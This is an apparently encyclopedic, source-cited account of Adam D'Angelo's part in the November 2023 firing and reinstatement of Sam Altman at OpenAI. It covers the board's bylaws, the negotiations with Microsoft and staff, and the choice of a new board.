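# Adam D'Angelo in the negotiations over Sam Altman's return to OpenAI

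## The board that fired Altman and D'Angelo's place on it

Adam D'Angelo is an American technology executive who co-founded the question-and-answer website Quora and has been a director of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2018. On 17 November 2023, he and three other directors fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to employ them, and late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo took part in the talks that led to Altman's return and was the only one of the four directors to keep a board seat.

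The other three were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board had had six members until the firing removed Altman and an ally of his. The four who remained were the old board, which Altman and his supporters soon wanted gone. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley did not work for OpenAI and were its independent directors. None of the three held equity in the company, but the board could dismiss its chief executive without asking the investors who had put billions of dollars into OpenAI.

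### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its funders had committed $1 billion, and the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* recounts that the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. By 2019 they knew that their research would need enormous amounts of computing power, which donations were unlikely to cover. So the nonprofit created a for-profit arm that could take investments and pay investors up to 100 times what they put in. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted at the time that such a high cap would constrain anyone much.

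TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a board that headed the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which wholly owned a managing company that controlled the for-profit business. Investors and employees held their stakes lower down, through a holding company, and Microsoft had a minority share in the economic returns. None of those stakes carried a vote on who sat on the board. OpenAI replaced these layers in October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our structure* still describes the 2019 subsidiary as having been under the nonprofit's control throughout.

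In most startups, the investors would have made the final decision. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms usually take board seats in return for the risk they run. Together they often hold most of the votes, and through the board they can hire and fire senior managers. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, investors in a business owned by a charity can share in the profits but usually get neither a board seat nor a say in electing directors, because either would count as a conflict of interest.

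Microsoft was the extreme case, having committed $13 billion without getting a board seat. It did have some contractual power, as GeekWire found in the exhibits from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 gave the investors approval rights over "major decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. Approval required a majority by money contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these on its own. But this power did not help it get a chief executive reinstated. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights".

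Investors had informal leverage over the board. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that they could apply public pressure or perhaps withhold future funding, and that Microsoft could go further and cut off the computing power on which OpenAI's products ran. These measures could make the directors' position miserable, but investors could not remove them.

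The directors also did not owe investors a profit. Under its charter, OpenAI owed its primary duty to humanity, and the for-profit's launch terms, quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), put the mission ahead of any obligation to make money. The firm adds that nonprofit board members still have ordinary fiduciary duties. These duties and the mission came into conflict on the afternoon of the firing, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, also a director, later testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

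### Four votes out of six

The bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, set the rules for removing a director. Some nonprofits have outside members who elect the board, but OpenAI's directors were its only members, so they alone elected and removed one another. They could remove a colleague with or without cause. They could also do it without a meeting or warning, by written consent, if enough of them signed to pass the motion with every member present and voting.

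Dismissing a chief executive was a separate act with stricter rules in the bylaws. The board could remove any officer without cause, but a special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and a decision without a meeting required every director's written consent. Altman was a director, as was his ally Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. Under these rules, a majority could first remove both men as directors by written consent, and the remaining directors, now the whole board, could then dismiss Altman unanimously. The published accounts do not describe the legal steps, and Confino places Brockman's removal from the board shortly after Altman's firing, so the four may have proceeded in some other way. The 2017 text is also only a guide to the rules of 2023. It capped the board at seven directors, and OpenAI later had nine, so it must have been amended.

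By November 2023 the board had shrunk from nine members to six. Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn), Shivon Zilis (a venture capitalist) and Will Hurd (a former Republican congressman) had left earlier in the year. That left three insiders (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three independent directors (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley).

The three departures reduced the board from nine members to six, and the majority needed from five to four. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had thought it unfeasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. New appointments could have made it unfeasible again, and the directors had been quarrelling with Altman for months over whom to appoint to the three empty seats. Adding two directors would have raised the majority to five, though adding one would have left it at four.

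Because Altman and Brockman were certain to object, the plan also needed the support of the other four directors. Any one of them, including D'Angelo, could have stopped it by declining to take part.

The same rules shaped what came afterwards. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, three votes made a majority of the remaining four, so the independent directors could keep control even if Sutskever stopped supporting them. They could also resign at any time. But under the bylaws only sitting directors could fill an empty seat, so anyone who wanted a new board needed the existing directors to elect new members before they all left.

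OpenAI has since made its chief executive harder to dismiss. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a summary of evidence from the Musk trial in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that dismissal now requires the approval of two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

### The firing

The four voted one by one on the afternoon of 16 November, on a video call that lasted about 15 minutes. That evening they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, of their decision; they had chosen her as interim CEO. At noon Pacific time the next day they told Altman, again by video, and immediately published the news. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that a review had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. It gave no examples. The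 board also removed Brockman as chairman and director. It wanted him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours.

### D'Angelo's part

D'Angelo was 39 at the time and had spent his career in consumer internet companies. He went to school with Mark Zuckerberg, and the two wrote a program that suggested music. He studied at the California Institute of Technology and was Facebook's first chief technology officer, from 2006 to 2008. In 2009 he founded Quora with Charlie Cheever, another Facebook engineer, and he ran it until November 2026, when he became executive chair. Critics later asked whether Quora's chatbot service, Poe, gave him a conflict of interest.

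The fullest early account of the crisis, a December 2023 New York Times article (also published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*), calls D'Angelo the "lead independent director". That description suggests that outsiders treated him as the director to contact, but it is less clear that he had any extra authority. The 2017 bylaws define no such office and give each director one vote, and OpenAI's announcement lists him as one of three independent directors without singling him out.

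Some evidence suggests that D'Angelo did more before the firing than vote. In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting his executives against each other. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. When Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked him to prepare the memo, and that the one who asked was "most likely" D'Angelo.

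Sutskever could not say when the request came or recall D'Angelo's exact words, only that he had asked something like whether Sutskever had screenshots. A moment later he said the request had come either from D'Angelo or from all three independent directors together, but he did not remember which. He was clear that he had already been discussing Altman with them before anyone asked for documents. The testimony suggests that D'Angelo probably helped turn spoken complaints into a written file, but it does not show that he originated the plan. By Sutskever's account, he himself thought Altman should go, and most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

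D'Angelo's other recorded act from before the talks is a phone call with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. When Nadella heard the news on 17 November, he first called Murati, who could not explain the board's reasons, and then D'Angelo. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Nadella asked what Altman could have done to make the board act so abruptly, and whether there was anything nefarious, and that D'Angelo said no and spoke in generalities, leaving Nadella as confused as before.

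Nadella's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 fits this. According to Courthouse News, he said that he could get no clear answers from board members about the specifics of their decision, and that the whole affair struck him as "amateur city". Legal advice may explain why the directors said so little. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said in public about the removal, and that same afternoon they told about 15 executives that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. D'Angelo would naturally have been equally guarded with Nadella, though nobody has reported that he did so on advice.

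Whatever the reason, D'Angelo's answer was awkward for the board. Fraud or another crime might have given Microsoft cause to keep its distance from Altman, but D'Angelo had told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that there was none, and gave no other reason for the firing. By the next day Nadella was backing Altman, satisfied that he had committed no crime.

### How the story is known

The evidence for these days comes from press accounts, court records and company statements. Press accounts came first and are the most vivid. The New York Times interviewed more than 25 people for its reconstruction, but many are unnamed, and most people close to the events had a side. Court records from *Musk v. Altman* are more reliable because they include text messages written at the time and testimony under oath. However, GeekWire notes that the exhibits it read were a selection filed to support Musk's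 claims, and witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Company statements establish dates and official wording but can be euphemistic. OpenAI's announcement said Brockman was "stepping down" as chairman, though his colleagues had removed him. Sources sometimes disagree even on simple facts. According to GeekWire, Murati warned Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, while Confino relays a report that Nadella heard only a minute before the public did.

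D'Angelo does not appear to have publicly described what he did that week, in testimony or elsewhere, so his part is known almost entirely through other people, several of whom were negotiating against him. Toner, by contrast, gave a long interview about the firing in May 2024, which Fortune (2024) described as her first extensive remarks on it. Jurors heard from her and McCauley in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Sutskever, Brockman and Bret Taylor, OpenAI's current chairman, among the other witnesses.

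## The first talks, 18 and 19 November, and the appointment of Emmett Shear

### The executives' threat

OpenAI's senior staff began pressing the board to resign within hours of the firing. On the afternoon of 17 November, about 15 executives met in a San Francisco conference room to question the directors, who had dialled in. The executives said they would all leave unless the board resigned that night. At this meeting, Kwon and Toner clashed over letting the company collapse. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes Toner as saying, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

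Sutskever gave a similar account under oath in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He recalled the executives arguing that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would go against the mission. He said Toner contradicted them, and he thought she had been even more direct than his paraphrase.

Because OpenAI's duty to humanity came first, a director who believed that an OpenAI under Altman might do more harm than no OpenAI at all could still think the firing right even if the entire staff left. Most boards would have to treat such a loss as decisive. Toner said only that the company's destruction "could" fit the mission, and nobody has reported D'Angelo or McCauley saying the same. Still, at least one director did not see the company's collapse as the worst possible outcome, although the executives were counting on the directors to see it that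 way.

The threat was also weaker on Friday than it later became. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that several important employees besides Brockman resigned that day. But Murati, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, stayed and lobbied from inside, and no account describes a mass departure that night. Anyone who left had no new employer waiting, since Microsoft made its offer only late on Sunday.

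### The Saturday call

The meeting had nevertheless rattled the directors. Customers were considering switching to rival products, and Google was already trying to recruit OpenAI's best people. Just before 8 a.m. on Saturday 18 November, D'Angelo and McCauley called Altman at his home in San Francisco. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that they asked him to help stabilise the company.

Altman testified in May 2026 that he doubted a lack of candour was the full reason for his firing, and added that "they asked me to come back the next morning", the Daily Journal reported. He implied that a board that really thought he was a liar would not have wanted him back within a day.

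That argument depends on what D'Angelo and McCauley said, and D'Angelo does not appear to have given his own version. If they offered Altman his job, they undermined much of their case for firing him less than a day after doing so. If they asked only for help in calming the staff, they were repeating the board's request on Friday that he support the interim CEO, which he had promised to do. The call probably fell somewhere between the two. The board did consider reinstating him that day, but it wanted new directors who could control him, which suggests that it still distrusted him. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), Altman testified that he was still very angry when he discussed a return with board members, and that he was willing to come back only on different terms.

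Altman has also said that the idea of returning came from the board. Fortune (2024) quotes him telling an interviewer at Davos that he had not really thought about it until board members called that morning. In the press reconstruction of Friday night, however, Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and the investor Ron Conway had already urged him to fight, and he had decided to take the company back. Oreskovic relays a report that Altman and Brockman also spent that night sketching out a new AI company and discussing which colleagues to bring. Whichever version is right, Altman was in a position to refuse when D'Angelo called.

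### A go-between and a reserve plan

The board's first proposal for a new director was Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter and former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Both sides quickly accepted him, and he agreed to help them negotiate. A Financial Times account carried by Today in the Markets lists him, with Chesky and Conway, among the people who rallied to Altman's side, which may help explain why Altman's camp accepted him so quickly. For the board, it meant that the one new director everyone agreed on might not be much of a check on Altman, so the choice of the others mattered more.

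More than two dozen of Altman's supporters gathered at his house on Saturday to lobby for his return. Murati, the interim CEO, joined them and told the board that she could no longer do the job. Toner later testified that Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would serve. Toner thought Murati's own support would have made the decision legitimate, because her conversations with the directors had been a significant reason for the firing, but Murati would not tell her team so. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that she could determine the outcome herself.

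The board therefore began looking for another interim CEO in case the talks with Altman failed. It seems to have had no substitute ready. Sutskever testified that the removal had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

The pressure grew through the day. Lightcap told staff in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Oreskovic cites a Forbes report that investors were planning with Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and a cutoff of computing power. In the evening Altman posted on X that he loved the OpenAI team, and dozens of employees replied with hearts. According to several sources cited by Heath in *Turmoil at OpenAI*, the hearts were meant to show the board who would follow Altman to a new company.

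By then the press was reporting that the directors had provisionally agreed to resign and reinstate Altman, then wavered and let a 5 p.m. deadline pass. Kwon wrote to staff that night that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back. A settlement was further away than these reports suggested. The board found it easier to accept that Altman might return than to agree with him on who would supervise him, which was still unresolved.

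### Sunday's deadline and the three obstacles

Altman and his allies set another deadline, saying that everyone would leave unless the board resigned by 10 a.m. on Sunday 19 November. Altman went to OpenAI's office to be there for the announcement of his return, and Brockman went too.

The directors could hardly meet this demand as it stood, because they had to elect successors before they left. This may explain why, according to *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), they had agreed in principle to go by that afternoon but refused to make it official and were still vetting replacements.

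Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo spent the day in video meetings from their homes. They said they were open to Altman's return if the two sides could agree on new directors. Altman's camp proposed several people, including Penny Pritzker, commerce secretary under Barack Obama, and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser does not report why these candidates were not chosen, but each side had reason to be wary of the other's candidates because the new directors would decide whether anyone could dismiss Altman again.

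They also disagreed over whether Altman should regain his board seat. As a director, he would vote on new directors and so help choose the people supervising him. They had already disagreed over board appointments before the firing.

The last obstacle was the board's wish to have a law firm review Altman's leadership. An outside review could test the board's reasons for firing him without the directors having to argue them in public, but for Altman it presumably meant returning under suspicion. The board was in a poor position to insist on such safeguards because it still had not described the conduct that concerned it. Investors and executives asked privately for details and got none. A person with direct knowledge of the board's position told the Financial Times that the directors were under legal constraints during the talks.

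There was also no neutral party with real power to push the two sides together. Chang and colleagues write that Nadella led the talks between them, but on Saturday he had suggested that Altman could come to Microsoft instead, and by Sunday he was Altman's most powerful backer.

### D'Angelo's "configuration"

Altman's texts to Murati, which lawyers showed at the 2026 trial, are the best evidence of what D'Angelo was doing that day. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, counts 78 messages between Altman and Murati over 14 hours. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". He added that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work", and that it was time to prepare for "plan b".

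This is Altman's account of an offer he had rejected. He did not specify the configuration, but he most likely meant a line-up for the new board, and "plan b" was probably the move to Microsoft. The message is still useful evidence because Altman wrote it privately at the time, to someone who was dealing with the board herself and could have corrected him. It suggests that D'Angelo was looking for a compromise on Sunday and trying to persuade his fellow directors as well as Altman. He could not have settled the matter alone, since any new board needed three votes.

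The times in the exhibit of the texts are probably in Coordinated Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in November. Field places a later and much-quoted part of the conversation, in which Murati tells Altman that a new chief executive is coming, at around 2:30 a.m. on Monday. By that time in San Francisco, Nadella had announced, just before midnight, that he was hiring Altman, and Shear had already met the staff, yet in the texts Altman still asks who the new chief executive is. Murati also writes that the board wants someone in place "tonight". If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, the exchange took place at about 6:30 p.m. on Sunday, which fits the other accounts of that evening. If the same correction applies to the whole thread, it began on Sunday morning and ended around midnight, and D'Angelo's attempt at a compromise was part of Sunday's negotiations.

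The texts also show that Murati, while still interim CEO, had rehired Altman. He asked her whether D'Angelo knew, and she said yes. Her reply is the only evidence that D'Angelo knew, and nobody has reported his reaction. Murati could not make Altman chief executive again, because the board filled that post. But if D'Angelo did know, he would have seen that the person the board had chosen to run OpenAI was working to reverse its decision to fire Altman, which would have given the directors a reason to replace her quickly.

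### The choice of Emmett Shear

With no deal close, the board told Murati on Sunday evening that it was appointing Emmett Shear. Shear was a co-founder and former chief executive of Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming service. He had no part in the dispute and had argued publicly for developing AI slowly and safely, which probably appealed to directors who worried about the technology's dangers.

Shear was only partly a choice for caution. Fortune (2023) quotes a post in which he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he was "not crazy enough to take this job" without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. After Toner's remark, some of the directors' critics feared that they wanted to shut the business down, but Shear's post implied that he would not have taken the job on those terms.

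The directors had considered other people. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported that the board approached Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found its rival Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, though a source in Today in the Markets denied this. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic was initially excited about a merger. Toner publicly disputed his claim that she had suggested the merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

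Altman learned of the appointment from Murati. He texted her to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", because Nadella and others were anxious. She answered "Directionally very bad". He asked to join the meeting, and she told him that the board did not want him there. Altman, who had arrived at the office confident, offered to "just walk away" if that would help, and worried that the directors might be preparing lawsuits against him. Murati wrote that the directors had explained to her why he could not be chief executive, and that his replacement was a "rando twitch guy". Fortune and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quote parts of the exchange.

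Altman could not understand the reversal and asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". The board was probably willing to have him back under directors it trusted to restrain him, and turned to Shear when it could not get them. The directors may instead have been stalling while they looked for a successor, a search they had started on Saturday, but D'Angelo would then have had little reason to press his colleagues for a compromise.

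Altman had also asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employee letter, which became public the next day. She thought it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want Altman in control of artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build. She was summarising other people's views during a crisis and may have exaggerated, but her summary fits what Toner had told the executives on Friday.

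In a statement that night, the board called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and accused Altman of a lack of transparency that had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It still gave no examples. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name to the statement.

Altman left the building, telling Chesky and others that he was going to Microsoft. Shear came to the office later that evening to introduce himself, and Sutskever used the company's messaging system to invite the staff to an all-hands meeting. Employees replied with many middle-finger emojis. Most of those still in the building went home, and about a dozen attended the meeting.

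## How the employee letter, Microsoft's offer and Shear led to a deal

On Sunday night the old board still had all four of its votes and a new interim CEO, and nobody outside it could remove a director. Two days later, under the same rules, it agreed to take Altman back because the consequences of holding out had become far worse.

### Microsoft's offer

Nadella had begun preparing an alternative on Saturday. He texted Altman at 7:42 that morning, and Altman replied that he was on a board call, presumably the one with D'Angelo and McCauley. Nadella told him to call afterwards because he had "one idea". By 8:25 p.m., GeekWire reports, Nadella had passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. It said Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and would file the papers as soon as the state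 office opened on Monday. Altman acknowledged the message.

Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the equity OpenAI had promised them. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* describes a text exchange in which Lightcap gave Altman and Nadella a figure of $25 billion, or $29 billion if Microsoft also paid for Sutskever's vested shares. Lightcap, still OpenAI's chief operating officer, was lobbying the board to bring Altman back while also helping to estimate the cost of moving the company's staff to Microsoft.

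Just before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced on X that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to "lead a new advanced AI research team", and invited their colleagues to follow. He also wrote that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear, according to Shacknews' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman & Greg Brockman to lead new advanced AI* (2023).

Nadella had good reason to keep both options open. Microsoft had built many of its own products on OpenAI's models, and he testified that hiring Altman was "definitely not my preferred thing". He thought it would be worse if the staff left for Microsoft's competitors. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was already offering to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. On Monday Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that the company would not lose researchers to "Demis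 or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and Musk, who had founded a rival company that year. Nadella signalled the same day that Microsoft would take a bigger part in OpenAI's governance, according to *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023). This suggests that he did not expect OpenAI to collapse.

### The employee letter

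The staff's letter to the board, ready since Sunday, became public on Monday. The signatories threatened to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They did not know the board's reasons, so they criticized its methods instead, writing that the process of removing the two men had "jeopardized all of this work".

The employees also complained that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". Field notes that Murati was the first to sign the letter. The directors could fairly have replied that she had told them on Saturday she could no longer do the job.

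Published counts of the signatures differ, partly because the number kept rising. Today in the Markets reported that more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed by Monday morning. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported more than 700 by the same morning, but its account appeared weeks later and may have compressed the day's events. By Tuesday evening, according to Today in the Markets, all but 20 employees had signed, or about 750 people (97%).

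On Sunday night, in the lobby of OpenAI's office, Brockman's wife, Anna, begged Sutskever in tears to reconsider, and he did not respond. By the next morning he had signed the employee letter and posted on X that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. Asked under oath why he had changed sides, he gave the same argument the executives had made on Friday: "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

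Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked whether it was for real this time, and she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed the employee letter. The deal took almost two more days. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had a majority without Sutskever, but if one of them also changed sides, the board would be split two against two.

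### Why the threat was credible

Microsoft's offer gave the staff somewhere to go, which the executives had lacked on Friday. Scott publicly told the signatories that Microsoft had a role for each of them, if needed, at matching compensation. The letter in turn made the offer far more dangerous to the board, because OpenAI could hardly have survived losing almost all its staff to Microsoft, though it could have survived losing only Altman and Brockman.

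The offer also meant that a director who distrusted Altman would have had little to gain by holding out. Toner had not ruled out letting OpenAI collapse. If its staff had scattered, their work might have slowed down. But Microsoft was ready to employ them together, so they would probably have continued the same research under Altman, in a company that no nonprofit board controlled. None of the three independent directors is known to have given this as a reason for settling.

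Nobody can know how many signatories would have left. Signing was easy once most colleagues had done it, and many people probably signed to get Altman back and had no great wish to work for Microsoft. Altman said much the same in a message that OpenAI published after his return, thanking Microsoft's leaders for being ready to take everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". He added that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. The directors still could not safely assume that the signatories would stay, because even if half of them did, OpenAI would have lost several hundred people.

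Several people with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the staff revolt was the main reason the board gave way. Some investors believed that they had also influenced the board. An employee of a venture firm with a stake in OpenAI told the newspaper, in the account carried by Today in the Markets, that the threat of a lawsuit had helped bring the company "to the table". Investors had an obvious interest in thinking so, and they were unsure how to sue a board whose duty was to humanity.

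### The call at 4:30 a.m.

D'Angelo heard about the revolt when a frightened OpenAI employee woke him with a phone call at 4:30 a.m. on Monday, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports. The employee told him that the company would collapse unless he left the board within 30 minutes. D'Angelo hung up and realised that things had got worse in the previous few hours. Because the report describes his thoughts, the story probably came from him or from someone he had told.

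D'Angelo did not resign, and resigning would not have achieved what the caller wanted. His departure would have left three directors, and Toner and McCauley could have outvoted Sutskever. To bring Altman back, D'Angelo had to stay and persuade Toner or McCauley.

The talks were under way again that day. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, reportedly told staff in a memo that the company was in "intense discussions" with Altman, Shear and the board. Investors wanted a settlement before Thanksgiving that Thursday, so employees would not start the holiday unsure whether they had jobs.

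### Shear in office

Shear had taken over without learning why the board had fired Altman. SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023) relays a Bloomberg report that Shear could step down if the directors did not clearly explain the firing to him. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of the crisis, says he threatened to resign unless they provided evidence of wrongdoing. The newsletter names no source, and Bloomberg's sources said only that he might step down, so it is unclear whether he ever gave the directors an ultimatum.

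Even the milder version was serious for the directors. If Shear left, they would need a third interim CEO within a week, and few candidates would want the job after two people had given it up. They had already refused to explain themselves to Microsoft, the investors and the staff, and now the interim CEO they had chosen was asking for the same explanation. Nobody has reported whether he got it.

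By Tuesday, however, Shear was negotiating for D'Angelo and the rest of the board, while Chesky represented Altman and Taylor mediated, according to the Bloomberg report. Shear was well placed to do this because he had taken no part in the firing and had no need to defend it. Altman later thanked him for a "key and constructive role". This is weak evidence by itself, because Altman was generous to almost everyone in that message, including the directors who had fired him, but one of the Financial Times's sources also said that Shear had played a key role.

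Shear gave a short account on X after the deal. He wrote that he had not been sure of the right path when he arrived, and that this one had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". He mentioned neither an explanation from the board nor a threat to quit. He also wrote of "~72 very intense hours of work". OpenAI announced the deal soon after 10 p.m. on Tuesday, and 72 hours earlier was Saturday night, a day before his appointment. Either he was rounding up or he had been dealing with the board before he was appointed.

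### How Summers broke the deadlock

The two sides still could not agree on who would supervise Altman. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, D'Angelo and Altman talked on Tuesday to break the impasse, and D'Angelo suggested Larry Summers, a Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary, an idea Altman liked. D'Angelo and McCauley had also phoned Altman on Saturday morning, so SiliconANGLE cannot be quite right in presenting direct contact as a sharp change from the weekend, when the directors had supposedly refused to speak to him.

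Summers then took calls at his home near Boston from D'Angelo, Altman, Nadella and others, who asked for his views on AI and on management. He asked them about the turmoil at OpenAI and wanted to be sure he could act as a broker. He also met a condition Altman's backers had set for themselves, which was to find people investors would take seriously but others would see as independent enough.

Altman had been holding out for a board seat before Summers was agreed on, and he seems to have still expected one for part of Tuesday. In texts that day he told Nadella that things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five. Nadella asked whether the plan was still Summers, one other person and "you three", which presumably included Altman. The wording also suggests that Nadella had already heard Summers's name, so if D'Angelo was the first to raise it, he must have done so early on Tuesday.

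The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that the addition of Summers pushed Altman to give up the seat and accept an independent investigation of his leadership and dismissal. It does not explain why, but the likely reason is that Summers would have the deciding vote on the three-person board if D'Angelo and Taylor disagreed. D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman, while Taylor was closer to Altman. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had recommended him for the board months earlier. She also thought, though she was unsure of her memory, that Taylor himself had brought up his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. Altman could probably accept having no vote if the deciding vote belonged to someone who had not fired him, and the directors could accept Taylor if he did not control the board.

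### The names Altman tried on Microsoft

Meanwhile, Altman was asking Microsoft's leaders what they thought of possible directors. Their text thread of 21 November, which began with Nadella and Scott and later included Smith, became evidence in *Musk v. Altman*. The first public version had most of the names blacked out. Those names became public in May 2026, when Nadella testified.

According to GeekWire, Scott's "strong strong no" was to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Altman's camp had proposed her to the board on Sunday, so Microsoft's opposition may partly explain why she was not chosen. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game executive and venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's links with Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with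 Microsoft in AI.

Microsoft's executives also suggested other candidates for the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. Smith proposed Anne Sweeney, a Netflix director who had been president of Disney-ABC Television Group, and Leslie Kilgore, Netflix's former marketing chief. Scott offered a longer list and, as a joke, himself. None of them joined the initial board, though Desmond-Hellmann became a director later.

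Altman then put forward the final arrangement, in which Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would be directors and he would be chief executive without a board seat. The thread does not show who first thought of the three. Smith objected that Altman's future "would be decided by Larry", whom he considered smart but "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman answered that he would accept it, given his conversations with Summers and the state of things. He called it "bullshit", but said he wanted to "save this", and asked, "can you guys live with it?" These remarks are much less favourable than the report that he liked the idea of Summers, although he may have been complaining about the whole arrangement, including the loss of his seat. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

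The order of these messages is more certain than their timing. GeekWire places Altman's proposal in the evening, but gives 2:38 p.m. as the time he later thanked Microsoft's leaders. If that time is in Coordinated Universal Time, he thanked them at 6:38 a.m. on Wednesday in San Francisco, after the deal was public, which would fit the tone of his thanks.

Musk's lawyers used the thread to argue that Microsoft had strong influence over a nonprofit's board without any formal role in governing it. Their wider claim was that Nadella helped Altman get his job back, according to a New York Times report quoted by Vogel (2026) in *Trial update*. Nadella replied, in testimony covered by GeekWire, that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Altman similarly testified that the same board that fired him ultimately appointed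 the new members and rehired him, as Zeff reports in *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

Nadella and Altman were right about the formal position, since only the directors could elect new ones. But the directors needed a board that Altman would accept, and Altman was checking the candidates with Microsoft, which had offered to hire him and his staff. Through him, Microsoft could probably keep a name off the list. It was less successful at getting people on, and it did not stop Summers, whom its own president thought too risky. Nadella objected to Greene and Gordon to protect Microsoft's competitive position. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

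### Was D'Angelo the board's chief negotiator?

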